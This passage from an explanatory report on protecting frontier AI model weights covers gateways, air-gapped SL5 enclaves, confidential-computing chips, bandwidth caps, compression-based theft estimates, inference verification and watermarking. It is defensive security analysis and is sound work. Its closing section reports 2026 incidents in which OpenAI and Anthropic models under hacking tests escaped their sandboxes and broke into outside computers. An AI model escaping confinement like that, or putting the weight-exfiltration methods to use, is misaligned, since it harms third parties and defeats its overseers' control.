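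The reviewer's job is also difficult, because nobody can tell by looking at a list of 10,000 numbers whether it is a classifier or a small piece of the model. A 20 KB piece is only a hundred-millionth of a 2 TB model, but Thiergart's draft warns that an attacker could combine many permitted operations to leak data. It suggests hardware that runs only approved sequences of operations, but leaves open whether this is feasible for interpretability work. If a language model helps with the review, an attacker can write code to fool it.

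A company would probably use all three options, with a command line where there are no weights, a menu for routine work and signed code for the rest. The researcher can do most of her experimenting on the smaller model and submit only the final version. This hinders her only slightly if the two models behave alike, but much more if she is studying something only the largest model does.

### When the choke point fails

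A gateway is a choke point that all permitted traffic must pass through. A jump server normally stores little sensitive data on its disk. But as Kowalke explains, it holds the credentials of connected users in memory, and an intruder who controls it can act as any of them. Short-lived certificates limit how long a stolen credential works, but the intruder can collect new ones as more people log in. A strict list of permitted programs is a useful defence, and it is practical on a jump server because the server's work rarely changes.

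Some administrators use agent forwarding to keep their keys off the jump server. The key stays on the workstation, and the jump server passes each login challenge back to be signed. An intruder with full control of the jump server can't copy the key, but can send their own challenges while the administrator is connected, and so log in wherever the key works. Relaying a single encrypted connection from the workstation to the destination avoids this, because the jump server can't request signatures. Using a key that requires a touch for each signature also helps.

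Gateways also have ordinary outages. One that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. If a company runs two side by side and they fail independently, both will be down at once for only about 30 seconds a year. In practice, they often share software or a login service and fail together. Running two side by side also gives an attacker a second machine to try, and breaking into either is enough. Putting the gateways one behind the other forces the attacker to break into both, but an outage at either closes the path, which adds up to more than 17 hours a year. Thiergart's draft places encryption devices one behind the other on the links between separate sites, using two different suppliers so that a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic.

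Flaws in the gateway product may do the most damage, because they can let attackers bypass every login check at once. In late 2024, attackers reached computers at the US Treasury through a remote-support service from BeyondTrust, a company that also sells software for controlling privileged access. BeyondTrust told the department on 8 December that someone had obtained a key that secured the service. The Treasury told the Senate Banking Committee in a letter on 30 December that the attackers had used the key to override the service's security, connect to employees' workstations and read unclassified documents. The Treasury attributed the attack to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, and the service went offline.

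MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, published an account of a breach of its systems in April 2024. That January, attackers had used two zero-day flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, a remote-access gateway, to enter one of its research networks. They hijacked sessions to get past multi-factor authentication, then used a compromised administrator account to reach the systems that ran MITRE's virtual machines. There they installed backdoors and collected more credentials. MITRE had followed the advice of Ivanti and the government on securing the gateway, but it hadn't noticed that the attackers had already got past the gateway. It took the network offline after discovering the breach.

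MITRE has more security expertise than most organisations, so an AI company should assume that its own gateway will fail at some point. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. A gateway can be one layer, and the restricted interface to the weights could be the other, provided that someone who controls the gateway can't change the interface.

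### The zero-trust objection

Advocates of zero trust argue that a bastion gives too much access to anyone who gets past it. Shieh claims that most companies don't limit where users can go from the bastion, so one login opens the whole network. Users can also bypass the company's controls by carrying other connections inside an SSH session. Under zero trust, each person would reach only the resources they need, for as long as they need them, after checks on factors such as location and device. Shieh gives no evidence for the claim about most companies, and the post first appeared on the blog of Appaegis, which sells an alternative to bastions. Still, the attackers who breached MITRE did roughly what these advocates warn about once they were past the gateway.

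The usual reply is that a company can have a choke point and still check every request. Google's BeyondCorp, one of the best-known zero-trust systems, has a central gateway. According to Software Engineering Daily's *Google BeyondCorp* (2018), an engineer in a coffee shop and a human resources employee at a desk go through the same access proxy. Access depends partly on how sensitive the resource is, so the café menu is easier to open than the search engine's source code. RAND's SL3 and SL4 benchmarks also require both approaches, with progressively stricter zero-trust designs across the company and restricted interfaces to the weights.

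This reply answers most of Shieh's complaints, which are about bastions that check a user only once. It doesn't fully address the risk of a compromised gateway. In the Google design that Doyensec quotes, the proxy checks the user's permissions and then forwards the request. If the target relies on that check, an intruder who controls the proxy can send any request the proxy is allowed to make.

A company could close this gap by having the researcher's own hardware key sign each request and the target verify the signature. A compromised gateway could still block her requests, and perhaps read them, but it couldn't forge one. Every target would then need software to check signatures, however. Google likes proxies partly because they add security without substantial changes to the systems behind them, and this would give up some of that advantage. The extra work is probably worth it for the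 few machines that hold the weights.

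## Cutting the weights off from outside networks

Anyone who can send traffic to a gateway can look for flaws in it from anywhere in the world. An air gap prevents this by removing the connection. An attacker then needs a person, a device or a delivery to carry the attack inside, and may wait months to find out whether it worked.

The company also gives up a lot with an air gap, because people have to carry everything in and out. With a guarded connection, staff can install an update in minutes and customers can query the model. RAND recommends guarded connections at SL4 and complete isolation at SL5, except for copies in production use. It argued in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practices could not yet protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

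Thiergart's draft standard describes what isolation would involve for an AI company. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 whose technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier AI companies. The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first version therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It assumes attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The SL5 Task Force (2026) updated the draft on 4 June, but it is still numbered 0.1 and describes the same architecture.

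### An isolated network with enclaves inside it

The draft describes two nested zones. The company does its research and development in the outer one, the SL5 network, which has no connection to any outside network. The weight enclaves are inside the SL5 network.

The air gap is at the outer boundary. Thiergart's draft also calls the enclaves air-gapped, but this is a loose use of the term, because they have a guarded connection to the SL5 network. Researchers on that network can send requests to a model in an enclave and deploy signed code to it, and hardware limits how fast data can leave.

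With two zones, the enclaves' ban on untested and unsigned code doesn't slow most research. On the outer network, researchers can try unreviewed code in a confined environment and use lower-risk models that run outside the enclaves.

The rules for buildings are stricter than those for software. Every terminal on the SL5 network must be in a "Red Zone", a space built to US intelligence agencies' standards for secure rooms. A Red Zone has no wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video calls, and no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a vestibule with interlocking doors. Electronic equipment leaks radio signals that an eavesdropper can sometimes decode, so the racks in an enclave need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of 10 billion.

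One of the staffing rules could be very expensive. Two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times, and only people with the draft's highest vetting grade may enter without an escort. The draft reserves that grade for custodians of the weights. Read literally, it would require a custodian to escort an ordinary researcher all day, even if she never touches the weights. The company would have to vet most of its research staff as custodians, hire many escorts, or persuade the Task Force to change the rule. The draft doesn't estimate how much this would slow research.

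### Several sites

The SL5 network can cover several sites joined by encrypted links, including offices in a city such as San Francisco, if each site meets the same building standards. Thiergart's draft puts paired encryption devices from two different suppliers on these links, which follows the US National Security Agency's (NSA) "Rule of Two" for commercial products that protect classified information. Each device must be validated to at least level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. The NSA certifies stronger devices, but only the government and its contractors can get them.

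The encryptors are meant to fail closed, so a broken one blocks traffic instead of letting it through unencrypted. A single fault can therefore cut off a whole site, and the draft doesn't settle the backup arrangements. Encryption also doesn't stop an intruder who controls a machine at one site from using the link to reach another, so each additional site gives attackers another building to try to break into.

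The enclaves have tighter rules. Each must be in a single facility, and no network link may connect one enclave directly to another. If a checkpoint is too big for the outbound limit, someone has to carry it between enclaves on drives that are encrypted in case they are lost. In 2017, according to RAND, a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB device in the street. It held details of security patrols and plans for protecting the Queen.

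Couriers can move plenty of data on drives. One who takes a 12 TB checkpoint on a six-hour journey averages about 4.4 gigabits per second, which is faster than many office connections. The delay is a much bigger problem, especially when several sites train one model together. Each site works on different data and computes its own adjustments to the weights, called gradients, which the sites regularly combine. In the simplest method, they do this after every step. With 20-second steps, they would need 4,320 exchanges a day, and a courier might manage one.

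Thiergart's draft suggests training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, with gradients exchanged between sites once a day on physical media. It describes this idea as speculative and says that training across distant sites may be infeasible. A company can avoid the problem if one facility has enough power and space for the whole run. Otherwise it would need the rule to change, and the draft calls for evidence on whether any long-distance link, even with several encryptors, can withstand attack by a state.

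### Bringing in data and updates

A company that disconnects its research network still needs training data, software and documents from outside. Under Thiergart's draft, all of it first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software there scans for poisoned training examples, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and other inputs designed to make a model malfunction. Data that passes can enter the internal systems, while anything flagged is quarantined until a person has reviewed it. The company also records which version of the scanner checked each item, so it can rescan items when the software improves.

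The scan covers text, images, audio, video, code and configuration files, because a model inside might read any of them. The draft treats hostile content in these files as malicious code. That seems right, since English text that would do little to a conventional database can change what a language model does.

People can check only a small part of the data. Ten terabytes of text is roughly 1.9 trillion words. If the scanner flags just 0.1% of it, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 125,000 hours to read the flagged text, or about 60 years of full-time work. The draft allows the company to review a sample instead. According to the draft, the best available scanners are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and eliminating the threat will require research breakthroughs. Until then, an attacker who can publish something the company will want to train on has a way across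 the air gap.

Software updates take the same slow route. RAND's SL3 benchmark, which the higher levels include, requires critical updates to be installed on production systems within seven days. On an isolated network, somebody has to download the update outside, scan it, bring it in, and have it tested and signed before it can enter an enclave. Rushing these steps may let in a malicious update, but taking too long leaves a known flaw in place. Waiting is less risky than on a system connected to the internet because outsiders can't reach the flaw, though an intruder already inside the network can.

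RAND describes operations in which an attacker disrupts a critical service, hoping that staff will connect a debugging device to the isolated network to fix it. Under RAND's SL5 benchmark, staff may not connect such a device even when the system is down.

### How malware crosses an air gap

Stuxnet, a computer worm that came to light in 2010, is the best-known example of malware reaching systems with no internet connection. It targeted the control systems of the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, and could spread on USB sticks. A flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons let the worm run as soon as a user opened the stick's folder. It then looked for a particular arrangement of industrial controllers, changed the speed of the centrifuges they ran, and showed the operators normal readings. According to RAND, Stuxnet used at least four zero-days.

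Suppliers probably helped the worm get into the plant without knowing it. The security companies Symantec and Kaspersky traced the infections to five Iranian companies. Most of them worked in industrial automation, where engineers take laptops and files to their customers' sites. No government has officially explained how the worm finally got into the plant.

Some of Stuxnet's files also carried valid digital signatures, made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. A weight enclave that accepts only the AI company's own signature would have rejected those files. But the enclave's chips also have to accept firmware (their built-in control software) that the chip maker has signed. Someone who stole the chip maker's key could sign malicious firmware that the chips would accept.

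Attacks like Stuxnet have happened repeatedly. RAND cites the security company ESET, which counted 17 sets of malware that used USB devices to reach air-gapped networks over 15 years. States were probably behind all of them. Almost half ran automatically when someone plugged in the device. Almost half could also receive commands and send back responses, using the USB device to carry them.

Air gaps also fail by accident. Many classified US networks run software that constantly tries to contact the internet, to check that it can't. One expert told RAND that unintended communications happened about 300 times a year on such networks. An attacker with malware already inside could wait for one of these connections and use it.

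### What the chips have to do

Isolation does little against someone who already controls a server in the enclave. Encrypting the stored weights helps only until the model runs. The calculations need direct access to the values of the weights, as Anthropic's white paper explains, so some component has to hold them unencrypted. In an ordinary server, the main processor, or host, loads the weights and passes them to the AI chips, so anyone who controls the host can copy them.

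Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. In the version that Thiergart's draft asks for, only the AI chip can decrypt the weights:

1. The chip starts up, measures its own firmware, and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built into it.
2. The system that holds the weights checks the signature and the measurement. If both are in order, it sends the weights in encrypted form.
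3. The chip blocks the host's access to part of its memory and decrypts the weights there.
4. It checks the signature on each piece of code before running it.
5. It encrypts the results before it lets the host back into that memory.

The host handles only encrypted data, so an intruder there gets nothing useful. A large model runs on many chips at once, so the draft also requires encryption on the connections between them. The cores and memory also need protection against tampering, and a chip might erase its data when it detects an attempt.

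The draft finds that current chips fall short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the host's processor to isolate their memory and verify code, but the draft calls for the AI chip to do both itself. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. RAND pointed out the same omission in 2024, so the gap has lasted at least two years. Current chips also can't restrict a job to approved sequences of operations, though the firmware in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does this. Alternatively, a company could merge small operations into larger blocks and approve only blocks it has verified can't leak anything. It could do this without the chip maker's help, but the software would be more complicated.

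The chip's memory is another weak point. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* that confidential computing on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips controls who may read the memory but leaves its contents unencrypted. The chip reads the weights every time it runs the model, and decrypting them each time would make it far too slow. Someone who can attach a probe to the memory may be able to read the weights directly. Confidential computing does encrypt the connection between host and chip, which is useful because earlier researchers reconstructed a neural network exactly by monitoring that connection.

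Jain and colleagues estimate that confidential computing adds 10 to 20% delay, and say that most models run without it. They propose a lower-overhead measure, software that scatters the weights in memory so that a thief who copies the raw contents can't tell which piece goes where. In their tests on Llama and Qwen models, speed stayed close to normal. The method aims only to make theft harder. An attacker who controls the host can look up where the pieces are, so it isn't enough for an enclave that has to assume a compromised host.

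A company can't add most of these features after it has bought the chips. Designers have to build them in, which takes years, so Thiergart's draft tells companies to approach chip makers while a design is still on the drawing board. It doesn't know whether suitable chips will arrive by 2028 or 2029. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach that level. (Nevo was the lead author of RAND's 2024 report.)

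The draft calls for the company to test a sample of the chips when they arrive, before accepting them. This should catch a feature that doesn't work, but it is much less likely to catch sabotage. If someone has altered 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000 and the company tests 100, it has about a 10% chance of picking an altered one, and a well-made backdoor might pass the test anyway.

The high-speed networks that connect AI chips also lack safeguards that are standard elsewhere in a network. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, they have no points where a company can inspect traffic or enforce rules. A malicious program that gets onto one chip wouldn't meet anything like a firewall on its way to the others. The foundation says AI companies are left to treat their sites like ordinary data centres or improvise.

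### Where RAND and the draft differ

RAND and Thiergart's draft use the same definition of SL5 but would build it differently.

| | RAND's SL4 | RAND's SL5 | The SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside connections | A few, through simple special-purpose hardware | None, except for critical production uses | None |
| Where staff work | On site, or through the permitted connections | On site | At any secure site on the isolated network |
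| Moving weights to another site | A copy that several people have approved | Inside a sealed device that can't output them | On encrypted drives |
| Serving the public | Yes | From sealed devices | No |

RAND and the draft disagree most about portable media. At SL5, RAND wants any storage device that leaves the isolated network to hold at most a hundredth of the weights, or 20 GB for a 2 TB model, so that nobody can carry out a full copy. It suggests using optical discs. Removals should be rare, and several people have to approve each one. Under the draft's method, complete copies of the weights leave on drives, and their security depends on the encryption and the people carrying them. RAND's rule is safer, but it depends on the sealed device, and in 2024 RAND didn't know of anyone who had built one. A company that has to move weights today would have to use something like the draft's method.

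The draft lets researchers work from another city, whereas RAND's rule would have them travel to the machines. This helps a company that trains its models in a remote area with cheap electricity but has its researchers in San Francisco, though it makes the encrypted links more important.

### Models that the public uses

The draft's isolated network has no publicly accessible systems. This suits the draft's main use case, a company that is close to automating AI research and gains more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. If the company also sells that model to the public, a thief would target the copy that customers can reach, and the air gap around the internal copy would not stop the theft. The company can either keep its most sensitive model unreleased or find another way to protect the public copy.

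RAND suggests the sealed device for this. Banks and certificate authorities already use hardware security modules, tamper-resistant boxes that can sign or decrypt data with a secret key but never reveal the key. RAND's version would hold the weights themselves. It would answer requests and allow some fine-tuning, and the hardware would have no function for outputting the weights. (RAND asks for an enclosure that meets level 6 of FIPS 140-3, but that standard has only four levels.)

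The device has many unsolved problems. A popular model would need many of these devices working together fast enough to serve customers. When demand jumped, the company would have to load the weights into new devices quickly, without creating a copying function that a thief could use. The device would also have to limit the requests customers and researchers could make during fine-tuning, because a carefully chosen series of them might gradually reveal the weights. Until somebody builds such a device, a company can isolate its training runs, backups and unreleased models, but it has to serve customers over a guarded connection, with protection closer to SL4 at best.

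## Limiting how much can leave

A company that has to keep a guarded connection to its weights can still limit how much data goes out. This works well for weights because they are far larger than almost anything that has to leave. A 500-token answer is about 2 KB, so a 2 TB model is as large as a billion such answers. A cap that no researcher would notice can therefore make stealing the whole model very slow.

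The cap also works without anyone inspecting the data. A thief can encrypt or disguise the weights to fool an inspector, but sending 2 TB under the cap takes the same time whatever the data contains.

Limiting bandwidth does not protect small secrets. Even at 5 kilobits per second, about a tenth of the speed of a late-1990s telephone modem, a link would transmit a 256-bit signing key in a twentieth of a second.

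### A cap built into hardware

Thiergart's draft standard for SL5 caps the traffic leaving each weight enclave and requires hardware to enforce the cap. An intruder who takes over a server can change a limit set in its software, but a device with a fixed maximum bit rate enforces the cap no matter who controls the servers behind it. The draft also asks for monitoring of outgoing traffic, but the cap is supposed to hold even if monitoring fails to detect a theft.

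This works only if the protected models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, an assumption the draft states openly. If they aren't, the company needs other controls. Under the draft, companies must calculate the cap themselves from the size of the model and the attackers they expect. The draft gives no figure and lists the exact thresholds among its open questions.

The lower the cap, the more carefully researchers have to use it. The draft suggests several ways to save bandwidth:

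- Put systems that need a lot of data from the model inside the enclave, so that their traffic never crosses the boundary.
- Remove the model's "thinking" tokens, the working that it writes before it answers. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of working for a 500-token answer, this saves about 90%.
- Combine results inside the enclave and send out only the totals or the part that someone needs.
- Have the protected model write a high-level plan for an experiment, and let less capable models outside the enclave carry it out.

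Under a 5 kb/s cap, the interpretability researcher's 20 KB classifier would take about half a minute to leave, but her 40 GB of recordings would take two years. Removing the thinking tokens would also force anyone who wants to check the model's reasoning for signs of trouble to do so inside the enclave.

The company also has to add up the caps on all its copies of the weights. An attacker who has broken into ten enclaves can take a different tenth of the weights from each, so a theft that would take a year from one enclave takes five weeks.

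### Anthropic's limits

Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing bandwidth in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale and differs from RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits as preliminary. They were among more than 100 new security controls, many of which, such as two-party authorization, followed established practice, but Anthropic considered the bandwidth limits experimental.

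The limits also help detect theft. According to Anthropic, security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is taking weights. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time to make it very difficult to steal weights before being detected, but did not claim that they already were. Setting the limits had already helped Anthropic by forcing it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. It also described the limits as a step towards air-gapped networks, in case those become necessary.

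ASL-3 security is meant to protect against weaker attackers than the SL5 draft is. It covers criminal groups, corporate spies, and insiders without access to the systems that process weights, but not insiders with that access or state hackers who target Anthropic specifically.

Anthropic didn't publish the actual limits, and it doesn't appear to have announced a change since. In July 2026, *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) still listed bandwidth limits as part of ASL-3 security, but it cited the 2025 account, so it is weak evidence of how strict the limits are now.

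### How long a theft would take

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, give a simple formula for the time a thief needs. Their thief has already taken over a server that answers customers and can read the weights on it, but can't get into the building to carry out a drive. The company inspects outgoing traffic, so the thief opens many customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers sent to them. The theft takes T days:

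T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

- M is the size of the weights in bits.
- c is the compressed size divided by the original size, so weights squeezed to a sixteenth have c = 1/16.
- E is the number of bits the service sends to each user per day.
- N is the number of accounts the thief controls.
- s is the fraction of those bits that can carry hidden data.

If the company has the same chance p of detecting the theft each day, the thief's chance of finishing undetected is

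(1 − p)^T

On a plain link with a cap, the bottom half of the first formula is just the number of bits the link can carry in a day. A link of 10 megabits per second, slower than many home connections, carries 864 gigabits a day. A 2 TB model is 16,000 gigabits, so it takes about 18.5 days to leave. Compression shortens this in proportion:

| Compression | Data to send | Time at 10 Mb/s | Cap that stretches the theft to a year | Tokens per second under that cap |
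|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 TB | 18.5 days | 507 kb/s | 16,000 |
| 16 times | 125 GB | 28 hours | 32 kb/s | 990 |
| 100 times | 20 GB | 4.4 hours | 5 kb/s | 160 |

The last column counts 32 bits, or four bytes of text, for each token.

Slowing the theft to a year helps mainly if somebody is looking for it. If the chance of detection is 1% each day, a thief who needs 18.5 days has an 83% chance of finishing, while one who needs a year has less than a 3% chance. If the daily chance is only 0.1%, the thief who needs a year still succeeds 69% of the time. The delay still helps the company in that case, because newer models may have overtaken the stolen one by the time the thief has all of it.

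Brown and colleagues apply the formula to a 3.6 TB model with 1.8 trillion parameters and 100 million daily users. They assume that the thief controls at most 200,000 accounts, can use up to a tenth of the output, and has a 0.1% chance of being detected each day. If each user gets ten pages of text a day, stealing the uncompressed weights takes about 6,000 days, or 16 years, and almost certainly fails. If the weights are compressed to 1/32 of their size, the theft takes 188 days and succeeds 83% of the time.

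Images, audio and video are much bigger than text. If each user also gets one image a day, stealing the compressed weights takes less than four days. Half an hour of audio cuts that to four and a half hours, and half an hour of video to seven minutes. The paper therefore suggests putting the language model on separate machines from the image, sound and video systems, so that only text has to leave the machines with the language model's weights. The weights of the image and video models would still be on machines with a fast link.

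These times are rough estimates. They use the highest values the paper allows for N and s, which favours the thief. The formula also keeps p the same however fast the thief works, although 200,000 accounts would surely be easier to notice than 200. It also leaves out the computing the thief has to do on the stolen server to compress the weights, which might attract attention too.

### How small stolen weights can get

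The compression in the formula can be harsher than anything a company would use itself. A company compresses a model so that it runs cheaply, and the result has to work straight away. A thief can accept a damaged copy and spend some computing power on further training to repair it. Brown and colleagues tested how much of the original model survives this. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%:

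| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression | MMLU accuracy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5% | Measured |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% | Measured |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% | Measured |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% | Measured |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5% | Measured |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% | Measured |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% | Measured |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5% | Measured |
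| Llama-3-70B | 0.1 | 160 times | Not tested | Extrapolated |

The strongest evidence in the paper is the result at 1.15 bits, where the model lost only 1.6 percentage points and the repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, though 16 bits divided by 1.15 is closer to 14.

The abstract goes further, claiming that attackers could compress weights by 16 to 100 times with minimal trade-offs. The measurements don't support the upper end of that range. The smallest model lost 8 points when compressed 28 times, and the larger Qwen model lost 22 points when compressed only 11 times. The two results aren't directly comparable because the larger model got a twentieth as much repair training, but the table has no example of a large model that still performs well after extreme compression.

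The figure for Llama-3-70B comes from comparing the compressed weights with the originals. They stayed very close down to 0.1 bits per parameter. Larger models may compress better, since the error shrank as models grew in another family, Pythia. But nobody ran the compressed Llama model on a test, and weights close to the originals don't guarantee good answers.

Compressing a trillion-parameter model from 2 TB to 20 GB would leave 0.16 bits per parameter, well below the 0.58 bits at which the paper's MMLU tests stopped. A company should probably still plan for compression this strong, because it may keep the hardware that enforces its cap for years, and compression methods are likely to improve in that time.

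Some of RAND's limits look weaker if the weights can be compressed. Its SL5 benchmark allows a storage device leaving the isolated network to hold up to a hundredth of the weights' size, which is enough for a complete copy at 100-fold compression. Under its example quota of 1 GB a month per researcher, stealing 2 TB through one account would take 167 years, but stealing a compressed 20 GB copy would take only 20 months, or one month if the attacker controlled 20 researchers' accounts.

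A company can also try to make its weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues gave a small Qwen model extra training for this purpose, which made compression 3 to 10% less effective. At best, that would extend a one-year theft to about 13 months. They also considered regularly altering the weights, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. They concluded that an attacker could get around this and that it isn't enough by itself.

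### Enclaves with few outputs and services with many

A research enclave can work under a strict cap. A person reading 250 words a minute takes in between five and six tokens a second, so 160 tokens a second is enough to keep nearly 30 people reading continuously. The same cap is much tighter for a company that is automating its research, which is the draft standard's main use case. A few AI models writing code for use outside the enclave could use up the whole cap, and the company would have to rely heavily on workarounds such as sending out plans instead of code.

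RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a facility that would go further, running trained models at SL5 behind one-way links, with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says companies could build one now with proven technology. This is more optimistic than RAND's 2024 judgement that nobody could yet achieve SL5, but it applies to a much narrower kind of system. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step.

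A public service sends out far too much data for such a cap to work. For DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate an output of up to about 10,000 tokens a second per chip. At that rate, a 72-chip system would produce 720,000 tokens a second, 4,500 times the allowance of 160. With a compact encoding of two bytes per token, that is 1.4 megabytes a second. A thief who could use all of it could take out 2 TB in 16 days, or a copy compressed 100 times in about four hours. A popular service runs many of these systems at once.

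A company can cap a public service at the level of its honest traffic, which at least leaves a thief no spare capacity to use. To set the cap lower, it has to shrink the honest traffic. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) studied how far a model's answers can be compressed if a smaller model on the receiving side helps to reconstruct them. They compressed full answers to about 7% of their original size without losing any words. When the model first rewrote its answers more concisely, the compressed versions were 3 to 4% of the original size. At those rates, a 5 kb/s link could carry the equivalent of roughly 2,000 to 4,500 tokens a second. That would make a research enclave much easier to work in, but it is still a tiny fraction of what a public service needs.

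In their most extreme method, Claude Haiku, a small model, drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it. Claude Opus, a larger model, answers each question with one bit, and Haiku uses the answers to revise its draft. A company could therefore keep the large model behind a very tight cap on outgoing data and let customers interact only with the small one. On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku couldn't, the ten bits let Haiku solve 23 to 72% on easier tests and 7 to 38% on harder ones.

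However, most of that improvement may have little to do with Opus. When Haiku answered its own ten questions, it recovered 19% of the answers on a test of school mathematics, compared with 23% with Opus's help. On a set of competition problems, it did better alone, recovering 11% compared with 7%. Opus helped more clearly in geometry, raising the figure from 28% to 37%. Customers who pay for the large model would notice that they weren't getting its full performance.

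### Checking answers by running them again

If a company can't reduce its outgoing traffic enough, it can try to check that the traffic contains only what the model generated. Simple filters can catch long strings of digits or very odd text, but a careful thief can hide data in answers that read normally. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes a stronger check called inference verification.

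A language model chooses each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same prompt, weights and seed, it should choose the same tokens again. In practice, chips round their calculations slightly differently from one run to the next, and in the paper's experiments this left the choice open for about 2% of tokens. A thief who wants to pass the check can hide data only in that small amount of honest variation. The system works in three steps:

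1. A server between the model and the customers logs every prompt and answer, along with the seed and the exact version of the model.
2. A separate, isolated server picks a random sample of the logged answers and checks them with trusted code and weights. For each token, it estimates how likely an honest run was to produce it.
3. Security staff investigate when the differences are larger than rounding can explain.

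Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing one. The model has to write one token at a time, but the checking server already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens together, typically at three to ten times the speed. The server also needs to check only a small fraction of answers. A service that sends out 1 TB a day in 2 KB messages sends 500 million of them. If 1% carry stolen data, checking one message in 5,000 would turn up about 1,000 bad ones a day.

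Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B, a thief avoiding detection could use less than 0.5% of the output's capacity to carry information, so the theft would take at least 200 times as long. With 1 TB of traffic a day, the minimum time to steal a 1 TB model would rise from one day to more than 200. The 0.5% is an upper limit for the tested prompts, and the researchers expect a real thief to manage less. But they leave open whether a thief could write prompts that let the model's output vary more.

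The gain is smaller if the thief could never use the whole output. Brown and colleagues assume that s is at most 10%. Lowering it from 10% to 0.5% would make the theft about 20 times slower, although the two papers count capacity somewhat differently. Their 188-day theft would then take about ten years, and its chance of success would fall from 83% to about 2%.

The test wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of honest tokens. Even at a rate of 1%, an honest answer of 500 tokens would contain about five flagged tokens. The company therefore has to add up the evidence over many answers before it raises an alarm, and decide whether to do so by customer, by server or in some other way. The paper leaves that choice to the company, since nobody knows in advance how a thief will spread the data.

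The guarantee also assumes that the checking server can be trusted, that the thief cannot alter the log or predict which answers the server will check, and that every outgoing message matches an incoming one. The thief must also have no other way to send data, such as varying the time between messages. The checking server needs its own copy of the weights, which gives the company one more copy to protect, though it can put that server behind an air gap.

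Inference verification doesn't prevent distillation, because a rival can copy a model by training on its genuine answers, which pass verification. It also wouldn't catch a model whose normal output encoded its own weights, because rerunning the model would produce the same text.

The checks also happen after the answers have gone out, so a thief who doesn't mind being caught could try to take all the weights before anyone reacts, for example by copying a ten-thousandth of them from each of 10,000 servers at once. A public service therefore needs a bandwidth cap to slow this kind of theft, as well as verification to slow gradual theft.

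### Marking the weights

A company can also prepare for a successful theft by watermarking the weights, which means making small changes to them in a hidden pattern that it can later read back. If each server's copy has a different mark, the company can tell which server a stolen copy came from. This helps it find the weak point and gives it evidence for a lawsuit.

Brown and colleagues consider this the most attractive of the three defences they tested, because it takes little compute and is fairly robust. They put a 128-bit message, enough to record the time and the server, into one layer of a model, which took a tenth of a second on a single chip. They then trained the model further on 1.2 million tokens, as a thief might do to adapt it. Afterwards, fewer than 3% of the mark's raw bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message.

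The paper does not test the mark against someone trying to remove it. The thief it describes would also alter the weights much more than the test did, by compressing them heavily and then repairing them with up to a billion tokens of training, about 800 times as much as the mark survived. The owner also needs the stolen weights to read the mark, so the owner can't check for it if the thief keeps them on a private server and sells only the model's answers.

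## What happened when models were the users: the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI models had got onto the internet from test environments that were supposed to be closed, and had then broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies had been testing how well the models could hack. In these tests, a model works as an agent, running commands inside a confined computing environment called a sandbox to try to break into a target. The companies had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to see what the models could do without them. OpenAI's models reached the internet by breaking through a gateway. Anthropic's test environment was online with no gateway in the way, although both Anthropic and its contractor believed it was offline.

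### The one permitted way out of OpenAI's sandboxes

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent had its own sandbox, with a command line and other tools but no direct internet connection. Agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI ran JFrog's Artifactory as a package proxy, an internal server that downloads outside software on request and keeps copies. Some research jobs could also use WebCache, a service that fetched web pages under central rules.

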